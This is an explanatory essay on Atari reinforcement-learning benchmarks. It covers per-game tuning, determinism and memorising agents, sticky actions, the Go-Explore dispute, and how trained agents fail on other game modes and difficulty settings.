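Jaderberg and colleagues seem to have expected the best settings to differ between games. They drew the weight on UNREAL's pixel task from between 0.0001 and 0.01, and explained that they had to fit it because Atari games vary in how much their pixels change. Anyone applying UNREAL to a new game would presumably have to search for that weight too.

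This matters less for the comparison with plain A3C, which received the same treatment: 50 settings per game and the best three runs. Its disadvantage against UNREAL therefore isn't simply the result of less tuning. Jaderberg and colleagues also say that UNREAL surpassed Prioritized Dueling DQN, another descendant of DQN, but they didn't run a matching search for that agent.

To their credit, they published the scores for all 50 settings, sorted from best to worst. The plot shows that UNREAL depends less than A3C on well-chosen settings. That is more useful than the 880% figure to an engineer who can try only one or two settings.

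### Agent57 adjusts itself

An algorithm can also do some of this adjusting during training. Agent57 learns 32 policies, each with its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. With the highest discount factor, a reward eleven minutes of play away counts as much as one seven seconds away does with the lowest. Games such as Skiing need a high discount factor, but a lower one makes learning more stable in many others.

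The meta-controller picks which of the 32 policies to play next. Kapturowski and colleagues describe this as a non-stationary bandit problem, like that of a gambler trying to find the best-paying slot machine while the odds keep changing. Here the odds change because the policies are still learning, so a very exploratory policy might be the most useful one early on and a poor choice later. The meta-controller therefore judges policies only by their scores in recent episodes. In the version Badia and colleagues tested, the programs that gather experience use a window of 160 episodes and pick a policy at random half the time, which keeps them from settling on one policy too soon.

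The result resembles per-game tuning, since Agent57 can end up with a different discount factor on every game. But Agent57's training budget includes the frames it plays with unsuitable discount factors, whereas a researcher who tries 50 settings and reports the best three leaves out the frames used on the other 47. Agent57's procedure would also run unchanged on a new game, without anyone looking at the scores first. In the earlier example with two games and two settings, an agent that could find the better setting for itself would get close to 1.5 on a third game as well, minus whatever it lost while searching.

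Self-adjustment can require a very large amount of training, and Agent57 used 90 billion frames per game. It also does not remove the researcher's influence. Badia and colleagues took most of their settings from an earlier agent, Never Give Up, but changed the discount factors to allow higher values. They had also seen that a discount factor of 0.9999 helps on Skiing, one of the 57 games. The games they used to evaluate Agent57 therefore probably influenced the range of discount factors it chooses from.

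Side by side, the main agents compare as follows.

| Agent | How researchers chose the settings | Games in the results |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA(λ) agents, 2013 | search on 5 games | the same 5, plus 50 test games |
| DQN, 2015 | informal search on 5 games | 49, including the 5 |
| A3C, 2016 | search on 6 games | 57, including the 6 |
| UNREAL, 2016 | 50 random settings on every game | 57 |
| Agent57, 2020 | mostly taken from an earlier agent; it picks among 32 policies as it trains | 57 |

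### Lives, joysticks and time limits

Researchers' choices about the game itself can also make two scores incomparable, even when both teams tuned their algorithms the same way.

Many Atari games give the player several lives. If an episode ends only when the last life is lost, an agent may be slow to learn that losing a life is bad. DQN's developers therefore ended each training episode at the first lost life, but scored the agent on whole games. Machado and colleagues advise against ending episodes this way because it gives the agent information about the particular game, and because at least one earlier study had found that it can lower scores. Both conventions remain in use, partly because the popular software libraries have opposite defaults, so a researcher may adopt one without noticing.

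Researchers also choose the set of actions. In Phoenix, many of the 18 joystick positions have the same effect, and the ALE can cut the list to eight. Bellemare and colleagues had this option in 2013 but didn't use it. Jaderberg and colleagues did, which gave their agents between 3 and 18 actions depending on the game. According to Castro, most libraries now turn it on by default. With the shorter list, the agent doesn't have to learn which actions make no difference, because someone has already worked that out for each game.

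Time limits affect the best agents' scores most. Bellemare and colleagues stopped every episode after five minutes of play. An agent that never dies and scores at a steady rate would get six times as many points under a thirty-minute limit without playing any better. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) addresses this problem with a standard called SABER, which fixes all the environment's options and the procedures for training and testing. SABER removes the usual limit on playing time, so the results for some games list "infinite gameplay" instead of a score. It also compares agents with human world records, which are much harder to match than the professional tester's scores.

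Researchers also choose when to measure the score. DQN's developers tested their agent at intervals during training and reported the best policy they had found. Reporting the best policy can hide later failures. Machado and colleagues show that in the game Centipede, a later SARSA(λ) agent reaches a high score early in training and then collapses. The best score during training is also biased upwards, for the same reason as the best of ten settings, unless researchers test that policy again. Machado and colleagues recommend averaging scores over the last 100 episodes before fixed points in training, such as 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

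A common standard for all these options would make scores easier to compare, but it would not prevent tuning. A team could follow every rule of SABER and still search for the best learning rate on each game.

### What Machado and colleagues found, and what a review can prove

Machado and colleagues gave the first broad review of how researchers were using the ALE. They found that some had followed the 2013 split, some had chosen settings on the entire suite, and others had optimised settings for each game separately. They cite UNREAL for the last practice. They recommended going back to separate tuning and test games, and did so themselves, tuning on the original five games before running DQN and a SARSA(λ) agent on 60.

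Some of their advice made it into software libraries. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced the library of the same name, discusses how closely the library follows their guidelines. Like some other libraries, Dopamine doesn't end episodes at a lost life by default. Although a library can enforce a rule like this for all its users, it can't control which games a researcher looks at while choosing a learning rate.

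Machado and colleagues review practice through examples. Neither they nor Castro, in his more recent account, say what share of papers tuned on the whole suite or on single games. Estimating that share would require taking a representative sample of papers and recording where each setting came from. Even this would cover only what researchers wrote down. A team that tried a dozen network designs on all 57 games and published the last one might truthfully report a single group of settings and no per-game tuning.

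A review can establish that researchers had the opportunity to overfit and that some of them took it. It can also show that two scores in the same table came from different procedures, so a small difference between them shouldn't be trusted. It can't measure how much tuning raised the scores. UNREAL might do just as well on games nobody had tuned it for, but the only way to find out is to run it on such games with settings fixed beforehand. The 2013 agents were tested this way, and DISCO did far worse than its scores on the tuning games had suggested.

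### Castro's case for keeping the benchmark

By 2025, according to Castro, separate tuning games had become less common, and researchers usually used a single set of games for both tuning and testing. He recommends that papers state which games they used for each, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the test games. Many papers also use a subset of the suite to save computation, and he shows that the choice of subset can change which algorithm ranks first.

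Castro argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its settings than on its mathematics. One of his examples is SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of the game and practises in it. Its designers introduced the Atari 100k benchmark and reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow there, but they had used Rainbow settings suited to runs of 200 million frames. Another team then tuned Rainbow for the much shorter training budget and found it significantly stronger than SimPLe. Because that team had tuned Rainbow to the new benchmark, its result isn't evidence about other games either. Castro gives a simpler example from his own work with a colleague, in which DQN improved significantly when they used a newer method to update its network.

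Many researchers conclude that Atari is exhausted as a benchmark, and years of tuning have made it unclear what a further gain would mean. They have an incentive to move to newer benchmarks where improvement is easier.

Castro writes that the ALE may have outlived its usefulness if the goal is only to play Atari well, but he thinks it is still a good place to find out why algorithms behave as they do. Reviewers know the games well enough to judge results on them. New benchmarks often come from reinforcement learning researchers, who, unlike the makers of the Atari games, may build their own assumptions about learning agents into the tasks. Researchers can also extend the ALE instead of replacing it. For example, Castro and a colleague added continuous joystick control while keeping the games the same, so researchers can directly compare agents that choose from a list of actions with agents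 that use continuous actions.

Castro's argument is persuasive for questions that don't depend on a record score. To learn whether stacking four frames helps DQN, a researcher needs games on which the answer varies, and it doesn't matter if another agent has already reached 2,000% of the human score on them. Castro therefore wants papers to report results game by game, look for patterns in where a method helps, and check whether the gains persist when the settings change.

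Studying the familiar games for explanations is less persuasive as an answer to the worry about tuning, because an explanation found that way can be as specific to those games as a learning rate. A detailed breakdown of 57 results also gives researchers many chances to mistake noise for a pattern. Castro's recommendation to keep tuning and test games separate would guard against this too, if researchers looked for the pattern in one group of games and checked it in the other.

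## Experiments with randomness: agents that memorise action sequences

Testing an algorithm on games that were not used to tune it can reveal that it suits only a few games, but not that it exploits something all the games share. For example, the original ALE was deterministic, which let agents score well by memorising a sequence of actions. Researchers call such a sequence an open-loop policy because the agent repeats it without using the screen, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on the screen.

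The games were less predictable for human players. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers commonly used a formula that steps through a fixed, scrambled series of numbers. The formula advanced on every frame, including the title screen, and people wait for varying times before they start to play, so each game began at a different point in the series. River Raid varied its enemies' movements this way, but a program that always starts on the same frame always meets the same enemies.

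### The Brute

Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had written to exploit this determinism. It stores everything it has tried in a history tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node represents the whole sequence of actions and screens that led to it.

1. It plays an episode and adds any new actions to the tree, along with the rewards they brought. It needs to try an action only once at each node, because the result will never change.
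2. It works backwards from the end of the episode and updates the value of each action it took. As in DQN, this is the reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. Untried actions count as minus infinity.
3. In the next episode it follows the path with the highest value, with an occasional random action in case there is a better one. These random actions become rarer at nodes it has visited often, so it does less and less searching near the start of the game.

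Suppose the best path so far earns 500 points, and a random action two minutes into the game leads to 700. The Brute will then replay the first two minutes exactly and continue along the new branch. It does not learn why the action helped. The tree contains the screens, but in a deterministic game each action from a given point can lead to only one screen, so the Brute does not need to adjust its actions to what appears.

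In a 2015 comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues tested the Brute on the five tuning games from 2013 under a different evaluation protocol. After 50 million frames, it beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost on the other three.

The Brute overfits in both senses. Each of its policies works only for one exact version of a game, and the algorithm suits deterministic environments but almost no others. Yet it would probably pass a test on unseen Atari games, because they would be deterministic too.

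### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues' remedy was to make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action. If the agent chooses action a at frame t, the emulator executes

Aₜ = a, with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁, with probability ς

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action it executed on the frame before. The stickiness ς is usually 0.25. Repeating an action makes no difference while the agent is holding the joystick still, so the noise matters only when the agent changes its action.

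Each change takes effect on time with probability 0.75. The chance that the emulator executes a sequence with 20 changes exactly as planned is therefore

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. With 100 changes it is about three in ten trillion. An agent that watches the screen has much less to fear, because the delays are short. The chance that the old action is still blocking the new one after four frames is

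0.25⁴ ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%, and the average delay is a third of a frame, which is about six milliseconds. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) compares this to the imperfect timing of human players, who can't reliably press a button on one particular frame.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, DQN and a SARSA(λ) agent with and without sticky actions. The SARSA(λ) agent used Blob-PROST, a hand-designed description of the screen. In the table, "off" means the deterministic game and "on" means a stickiness of 0.25. The scores for random play come from the 2013 benchmark.

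| Game | Random play | Brute, off | Brute, on | SARSA(λ), off | SARSA(λ), on | DQN, off | DQN, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 435 | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

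With sticky actions, the Brute does about as well as random play on all five games. A single delayed action can produce a screen the Brute has never seen, and from there its tree is empty. DQN's score falls 11% on Asterix and changes by 3% or less on the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's performance drops substantially, although SARSA(λ)'s score falls 19% on Space Invaders.

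Because the agents in this experiment trained from scratch under each condition, the results show that DQN can learn closed-loop policies when the game is noisy, but not whether the policies it learned in the deterministic game relied on memorised sequences. Testing this would require training an agent without sticky actions and then evaluating it with them.

A lower score does not prove that an agent was memorising, because delays can make a game harder for any player that needs precise timing. Machado and colleagues tested DQN and SARSA(λ) on 60 games. Breakout, Gopher and Pong were the only ones where both agents scored lower than in earlier published results. The developers of *Dopamine* found that sticky actions usually reduced the scores of DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN. The library turns sticky actions on by default.

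### Earlier tests and other kinds of randomness

Hausknecht and Stone had already tested the same idea on two finished agents, whose neural networks came from simulated evolution instead of DQN-style training. One had evolved in fully deterministic games and was known to memorise action sequences. The other had evolved with 0.5% of its actions chosen at random, which lowered its scores but made it more tolerant of noise. Hausknecht and Stone tried three forms of randomness on 61 games, looking for one that would lower the memorising agent's scores without affecting the other agent's.

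Making the agent wait for up to 499 frames before starting changed the memorising agent's score on every game except Pitfall!, where it scored zero either way. But the delay also greatly lowered the noise-trained agent's scores. Replacing some actions with random ones greatly lowered the memorising agent's scores, even at a rate of 0.5%. Repeating the previous action instead lowered them just as much and had very little effect on the noise-trained agent, so Hausknecht and Stone preferred this method. Machado and colleagues later built essentially the same method into the ALE.

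Other researchers had been using several alternatives, each with its own problems:

- **Random no-op starts.** The agent does nothing for a random number of frames, often up to 30, before it starts playing. This doesn't interfere with the agent's choices, but the game is deterministic from then on. A limit of 30 gives at most 31 starting points, all within half a second of each other, and an algorithm like the Brute could learn a separate sequence for each. In Freeway the wait has no effect at all.
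- **Human starts.** The agent takes over at a point in a recorded human game. This tests it in more varied situations, but the game is again deterministic afterwards, and somebody has to choose the starting points. Scores also stop being comparable, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can't score the full 21 points.
- **Random action noise.** The emulator sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can mean falling off and losing a life.
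- **Random frame skips.** Each action lasts for a random number of frames. This is the closest to sticky actions, but every new action takes effect immediately, so the agent has perfect reactions. It also can't respond to anything that happens before the action ends.

Sticky actions avoid most of these problems. The game remains unpredictable throughout, and the agent can choose a new action while an old one is still repeating. In Q\*bert, for example, the agent can release the joystick before the character lands near an edge, and the unwanted movement will probably have stopped by the time it could carry the character off.

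### Agents that overfit in spite of the noise

Sticky actions are good at detecting agents that replay a fixed sequence. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) asked whether they also detect subtler kinds of memorisation. Instead of Atari games, they used small mazes that a program could generate in any number, so they could train agents on some and test them on others. The agent had to collect two good objects, avoid two bad ones and then pick up a key, for a maximum score of 2.1.

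A3C agents were trained on between 10 and 10,000 mazes. In the simplest type, a 9-by-9 room, the best agents always reached 2.1 on their training mazes, however many there were. On new mazes they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

Adding sticky actions to the training mazes did not reveal overfitting either. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly on the old ones with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Zhang and colleagues found out why by looking at individual games. An agent trained on 10 mazes would try to turn right, get pushed one square too far up, step back down and try again. It had memorised what to do at and around each point on its route, so it could recover from a small push. It failed when started elsewhere in the same maze, but random starts did not expose other overfitted agents, which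 had trained on many more mazes.

Training with sticky actions or random starts didn't prevent overfitting. In one version of the experiment, the program randomly made an object good or bad in each training maze, so there was no general rule to learn. Agents trained with the noise could still learn these arbitrary assignments, almost perfectly when there were few mazes. In the ordinary version, the noise slightly improved scores on new mazes.

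This kind of maze is more forgiving than many Atari games, because a wrong step usually delays the agent briefly instead of losing it a life. Sticky actions might therefore expose more memorisation on Atari than they did in the maze. But the experiment shows that an agent can pass the sticky-action test and still fail when the layout changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test environments even when the environment is noisy, which on Atari means testing agents on modified games.

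### The dispute over Go-Explore

In November 2018, a public argument began over whether an algorithm may exploit determinism during training if the finished agent doesn't depend on it. Researchers at Uber announced that their algorithm Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge, a game on which other methods had long failed. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, reported an average of 469,209 points, compared with a previous best of 11,347.

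Go-Explore works in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating similar ones as the same. It picks one, returns there by loading the emulator's saved state, and explores with random actions. If it finds a better route to a situation, it stores that route. This phase produces action sequences as brittle as the Brute's. In the second, a neural network learns by imitating the best sequences while the game contains some randomness, so the final agent is a closed-loop policy that chooses actions based on what is on the screen.

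The 469,209 figure also relied on code written for this game, which read the player's position, room, level and keys from the screen to organise the archive. Without that code, the average score was 35,410.

In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018), Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, said that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard" and simply searches, exploiting a deterministic game that it can reset. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI added that the assumptions behind many simulations don't hold in the real world. Lehman and colleagues had also tested their agents only with random no-op starts, although Machado and colleagues had recommended sticky actions a year earlier.

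In their reply, Lehman and colleagues agreed that tests should include randomness and said they hadn't known about the move to sticky actions. When they turned on sticky actions for the networks they had already trained, the version without game-specific code averaged 19,540 on Montezuma's Revenge and the version with it averaged 72,543. Both scores were still above the previous record, but the version with the code had lost at least 84% of its score. After they repeated the second phase with sticky actions, the averages rose to 33,836 without the code and 281,264 with it. The original agents had depended heavily on the absence of randomness, and further training recovered much of the lost score.

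"Go-Explore: a New Approach for Hard-Exploration Problems" accepted randomness in testing but argued that it should not be required in training. An engineer who has a simulator of a robot can make the simulator deterministic, find a solution there and add noise afterwards, and the paper argued that benchmarks should allow this. It conceded that an agent learning directly in the real world has no such option, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases. It acknowledged that a rival method, Random Network Distillation, still held the record on the benchmark with randomness during training.

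Go-Explore's use of determinism seems reasonable for problems that have a good simulator, but its scores aren't directly comparable with those of algorithms that can't save and reload the game.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) later trained a policy to return to earlier situations by playing, without reloading saved states or assuming determinism. It averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!, above the human averages for both. In the same paper, the version that reloads saved states reached 1,731,645 and 102,571. Both versions used game-specific code, and the tests used sticky actions. Reloading was a big advantage, though the scores of the version without it were still rising when training ended.

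By then Ecoffet and colleagues were themselves insisting on sticky actions. They excluded results tested only with no-op starts from their list of previous records, and described the conditions under which Agent57 had beaten the human score on every game as easier and mostly deterministic.

Togelius also thought Go-Explore might suit warehouse robots if the layout of the warehouse stayed the same. Sticky actions don't test whether an agent can cope with a changed layout, because they delay the joystick inputs but leave the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in the same places.

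## Experiments with the games' own modes and difficulty settings

A researcher needs a slightly different version of a game to test whether a trained agent can cope with faster bombs or heavier traffic. Many Atari cartridges already contain several such versions, and some contain dozens.

### The switches on the console

Besides the joystick, the Atari 2600 had a select switch for stepping through a game's modes and a difficulty switch for making the game harder. In Freeway, for example, the player has 2 minutes and 16 seconds to get a chicken across ten lanes of traffic as many times as possible. The eight modes vary how thick the traffic is and whether each vehicle keeps a constant speed. The difficulty switch determines whether a collision knocks the chicken back one lane or all the way to the kerb. Machado and colleagues call each combination of mode and difficulty a flavour, and write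 mode 1 at difficulty 0 as m1d0.

Until 2017, researchers could use only the default mode and difficulty of each game, because the ALE gave agents access to the joystick and its button but not the console's other switches. Bellemare's note *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, which announced support for the other settings, seems to treat this restriction as a gap in the software rather than a decision about method. He wrote that, because of it, agents had all been playing the easiest levels. He didn't expect the harder ones to cause problems in many games, but he suggested training agents on one mode and testing them on the rest.

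The list that Machado and colleagues published covers 60 games, 48 of which have more than one flavour. Those 48 games have 414 flavours in total. Asteroids has 66, Space Invaders and Bank Heist have 32 each, and eleven games have only two. The other twelve games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Asterix, have just one flavour each. The current list, in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, has grown to 104 games, 78 of them with more than one flavour. For the original 60 games, the total has fallen to 404 flavours across 46 games, because Krull and Skiing now have one each, although Pong has gone from four to eight.

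Flavours are attractive mainly because the games' designers made them to challenge human players, so researchers did not choose the changes to favour or disadvantage an algorithm. The changes are also small compared with the differences between two games, since the controls, graphics and general aim stay much the same. People are expected to transfer their skill from one flavour to another, and several of the manuals recommend learning the default game before trying the others.

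Researchers still have some influence because they decide which flavours to test. Space Invaders has 31 besides the default, and someone who tested an agent on all of them could make it look robust or hopeless by choosing which three results to publish. Some flavours also change the game considerably. In certain modes of Breakout the player can catch the ball, and in others the ball passes through the bricks instead of bouncing off them.

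### DQN on flavours it had not trained on

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) ran the first experiments of this kind in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default flavours of Freeway, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders, then tested the trained agents on nine other flavours of the same games without further training (zero-shot evaluation). For comparison, they trained new DQN agents from scratch on each of the nine.

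A changed game may simply be harder, so the default agent's score needs to be compared with that of an agent trained on the changed game. In Freeway m4d0, the vehicles' speeds vary at random. The agent trained on the default flavour scored 15.8 there, while an agent trained on m4d0 scored 29.9. In Space Invaders m1d0, the shields that protect the player move from side to side. The default agent scored 258.9, and the agent trained on m1d0 scored 753.6. The default agents reached 53% and 34% of the scores DQN achieved when trained on these flavours.

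In Machado and colleagues' benchmark, DQN scored 31.7 on Freeway and 687 on Space Invaders after the same number of frames on the default flavours. DQN can therefore learn these two changed games about as well as the originals, even though the policies it has already learned do not transfer to them. Zero-shot tests measure policy overfitting, so an algorithm can do badly on them and still do well on a new game if it is trained on it.

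A low zero-shot score could also mean that the new flavour needs a skill that agents cannot learn on the default. The Freeway results make this less likely. When Farebrother and colleagues tested the agents at intervals during training, scores on the other flavours rose at first and then fell as training continued. The agents had learned something that helped on those flavours and then lost it, which the default score alone would not have shown.

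### Regularisation and its limits

The same rise and fall is familiar from programs that label photographs, and Farebrother and colleagues tried two standard remedies for it, which few researchers were using in deep reinforcement learning. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. L2 regularisation discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

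error + λ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

where the w's are the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network with small weights usually responds more smoothly to changes in its input, so a slightly different screen is less likely to produce a completely different action.

With both remedies, DQN's zero-shot scores improved on most of the flavours. On Freeway m1d0 and m1d1, which have heavier traffic, the ordinary agent scored close to zero and the regularised agent scored 5.8 and 4.4. But regularisation lowered the score on the Breakout flavour. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* that regularisation reduced the agents' final performance.

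Farebrother and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, in which an agent starts with the network it learned on the default flavour and continues training on a new flavour. Regularised networks were a better starting point than ordinary ones and could save a great deal of training over starting from scratch. There were exceptions, such as one of the two Hero flavours, where the fine-tuned agents did worse than an agent trained on it from scratch.

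The gains on Freeway are weak evidence that the regularised agent learned anything general about avoiding traffic. A player who repeats one fixed action for the whole game scores 5.0 on m1d0 and 4.2 on m1d1, only 0.8 and 0.2 points less than the agent. An agent that had merely become less likely to stop for vehicles might do as well.

Farebrother and colleagues also tuned the strengths of the two regularisation methods on Freeway, the game where these methods helped most. The Freeway results are therefore a poor guide to how much regularisation would help on a game not used for tuning. Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders provide a cleaner test, and the results there were mixed.

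The study tested only DQN, on nine of the 73 non-default flavours that these four games offer. It shows that DQN's policies can overfit severely to one version of a game, but it can't show how common this is across Atari games or whether stronger agents do the same.

### All 72 flavours of three games

Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind addressed both gaps. They tested every flavour of the three best-selling of the same four games (Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway), so they could not select convenient flavours. They trained Rainbow-IQN, a stronger descendant of DQN, for 200 million frames with sticky actions. As before, they compared agents trained on the default flavour with specialists trained on each of the others.

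The table gives a selection of the results. The last column is the default agent's score as a share of the specialist's.

| Game | What changes | Default agent | Specialist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | a collision sends the chicken back to the kerb (m0d1) | 33.1 | 33.1 | 100% |
| Freeway | vehicle speeds vary (m4d0) | 18.3 | 33.3 | 55% |
| Freeway | thicker traffic (m1d0) | 0.4 | 25.8 | 1% |
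| Space Invaders | bombs zigzag (m2d0) | 1,243 | 2,250 | 55% |
| Space Invaders | shields move (m1d0) | 427 | 1,656 | 26% |
| Space Invaders | the player's cannon is wider (m0d1) | 106 | 1,939 | 5% |
| Breakout | the player can steer the ball | 212 | 420 | 51% |
| Breakout | bricks are invisible until hit | 22 | 247 | 9% |
| Breakout | race against the clock | 117 | 72 | 163% |

After the equivalent of 38 days of training on the default version of Freeway, an agent averages 0.4 crossings in mode 1 at difficulty 0 (m1d0), where traffic is thick. Holding the joystick in one position would average about five. An agent trained on that setting manages nearly 26, so the traffic can be crossed.

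In Space Invaders, a wider cannon is easier for bombs to hit. A specialist loses only about a tenth of its score compared with the default game, while the default agent loses 95%. A person would presumably notice that the cannon had grown and keep further away from the bombs.

Across all the changed flavours, the default agent reaches a median of 9% of the specialist's score on Space Invaders, 58% on Breakout and 3% on Freeway. The problem that Farebrother and colleagues found remained after four years of better algorithms and with four times as much training. The newer agent reached 55% of the specialist's score on Freeway m4d0, compared with 53% for DQN, and 26% on Space Invaders m1d0, compared with 34% for DQN.

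All these agents had trained with sticky actions, so they couldn't have been replaying a fixed sequence of moves. They chose actions based on the screen, but what they had learned applied mainly to one version of the game. Zhang and colleagues had found much the same in their maze experiments.

### When two changes interact

The designers combined the same few changes in every possible way, so Rusu and colleagues could study the effect of each one. Space Invaders has five changes that can each be on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 flavours. The researchers used analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each change and how much from particular combinations.

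In all three games, the effect of one change depends on which others are made with it. Moving the shields in Space Invaders cuts the default agent's score from 2,168 to 427, but if the cannon is already wide, moving them raises the score slightly, from 106 to 132. In Freeway, varying the vehicles' speeds cuts the score from 33.1 to 18.3 in thin traffic but raises it from 0.4 to 1.7 in thicker traffic. A researcher therefore can't predict how an agent will do under several changes at once by adding up the losses from each change alone.

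Results from one flavour of a game can mislead, which is a reason to test many. In Freeway, testing only on m0d1 (mode 0, difficulty 1) would suggest that the agent's skill transfers perfectly. The agent rarely gets hit on the default road, so how far a collision throws it back matters little. Testing only on m1d0 would suggest that none of the skill transfers.

### How good are the specialists?

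All these percentages depend on how well the specialists play. Rusu and colleagues searched for the best settings separately on each flavour. They tried every combination of two batch sizes (how many past experiences the network learns from at once), two update frequencies, four learning rates and two intervals for refreshing the second copy of the network. They ran each of the 32 combinations with two random seeds, for 64 training runs per flavour and 4,608 in all, and reported the average of the best three runs on each flavour.

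They acknowledge that picking the best runs biases the scores upwards. This inflates the specialists' scores and so understates the default agents' shares, but it can't explain most of the large gaps. For example, if the specialist's true score on Freeway m1d0 were 20 instead of 25.8, the default agent's share would rise from 1.4% to 1.9%.

A bigger concern is that some specialists scored poorly. In the timed version of Breakout, the ball and bricks behave exactly as in the default game, but the screen shows the time instead of the score. The specialist scored 72 after 200 million frames, less than the 82 that agents reached after training from scratch for 10 million frames. Rusu and colleagues call these low scores their most surprising result. The default agent's 163% therefore reflects a weak specialist at least as much as good generalisation.

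The specialists on Space Invaders weren't near the highest achievable score either. Another 10 million frames of training on the default flavour, with a new search over settings, raised the default agent's score from 2,168 to 33,090. Zero-shot scores of a few hundred points would be an even smaller percentage of scores that high. Zero-shot percentages are useful for showing that a policy has failed, but small differences between them mean little.

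### Learning a second flavour

A policy that fails at first on a changed flavour may still speed up learning there. To test this, Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned the default agents for 10 million frames on each changed flavour and compared them with new agents trained for the same number of frames. The table gives median scores over the changed flavours, as a percentage of the scores of the specialists, which trained for 200 million frames.

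| Game | Changed flavours | Default agent, no further training | New agent, 10 million frames | Default agent, fine-tuned for 10 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 31 | 9% | 16% | 64% |
| Breakout | 23 | 58% | 38% | 100% |
| Freeway | 15 | 3% | 27% | 57% |

Fine-tuning beat starting from scratch on 67 of the 69 changed flavours. These results support the prediction Machado and colleagues made when the ALE gained its new modes, that learning one flavour of a game would seldom hinder learning another. The clearest exception is Freeway m2d1, where the fine-tuned agent scored 0.00, an agent trained from scratch scored 0.74 and the specialist scored 27.3.

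On Freeway m1d0, the default agent averaged 0.4 crossings zero-shot but reached 23.6 after fine-tuning, while an agent trained from scratch reached only 5.9. The default agent's network had evidently learned much that was useful in thicker traffic, even though its policy failed there. A brittle policy is therefore a much smaller problem for a user who can train the agent further than for one who has to deploy it as it stands.

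Rusu and colleagues reported only the best runs from their searches over settings, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. But the medians on Space Invaders, 64% against 16%, leave little doubt about its direction.

### Training on several flavours

Rusu and colleagues tested every specialist on every other flavour of its game and found that, for many flavours, a specialist trained on a non-default flavour did best. When an agent played each episode with a policy chosen at random from the three best from other flavours, its median score was over 40% of that of the flavour's own specialist in all three games. But finding the three best requires testing all the policies on the new flavour, so the result isn't purely zero-shot. On Breakout, choosing at random from all the other specialists did worse than using the default agent.

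In *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Taiga and colleagues trained a single agent on several flavours of a game from the start, then fine-tuned it on flavours that were not in its training set. They used IMPALA, an algorithm that, like A3C, learns a policy along with an estimate of future rewards.

Agents that trained on more flavours generalised better when the total amount of pretraining was fixed, even though they practised each one less. In some cases the advantage remained after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, the standard amount of training for learning a game from scratch. Larger networks became important as the number of flavours grew, apparently because the small networks that most researchers use on Atari were adequate for one version of a game at a time but not for many.

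This fits Zhang and colleagues' maze results, in which agents trained on 1,000 layouts did far better on new layouts than agents trained on 10. Much of the policy overfitting on Atari may therefore come from the usual practice of training on a single version of each game, rather than from a defect in any particular algorithm. For example, an agent trained with only one width of cannon gets no experience of how a different width affects play.

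*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) instead used flavours as a sequence of tasks. Its agent learned one flavour of a game such as Crazy Climber from scratch, then adapted what it had learned to three more in turn. The agent describes the game with a set of internal variables and can add new ones when the existing ones can't capture a change in the task. Atari flavours tested this ability less clearly than the paper's other tasks did, because a new mode usually changes how things behave without adding anything visible to the screen.

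Training on several flavours in turn tests whether a method can build on earlier learning, but not whether the first policy was brittle, because the agent trains on each new flavour before the final scores. This approach and training on many flavours are both closer to what a person does with a new cartridge than a zero-shot test is.

### How researchers have used flavours

These studies used flavours to investigate generalisation and transfer, but the standard benchmark still uses one flavour per game. The 2024 paper on causality-guided self-adaptive representations notes that most Atari studies evaluate methods on fixed tasks. According to the Farama Foundation, mode and difficulty are optional settings in the software, so a researcher who doesn't set them gets the default flavour. The share of papers that use flavours would be hard to estimate without reading a large sample, because a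 paper can use them in one experiment and report its main results on the defaults.

Most libraries default to a shortened list of joystick actions. This list can differ between flavours, so a policy trained on one flavour may lack an action it needs in another. Rusu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every agent all 18 actions.

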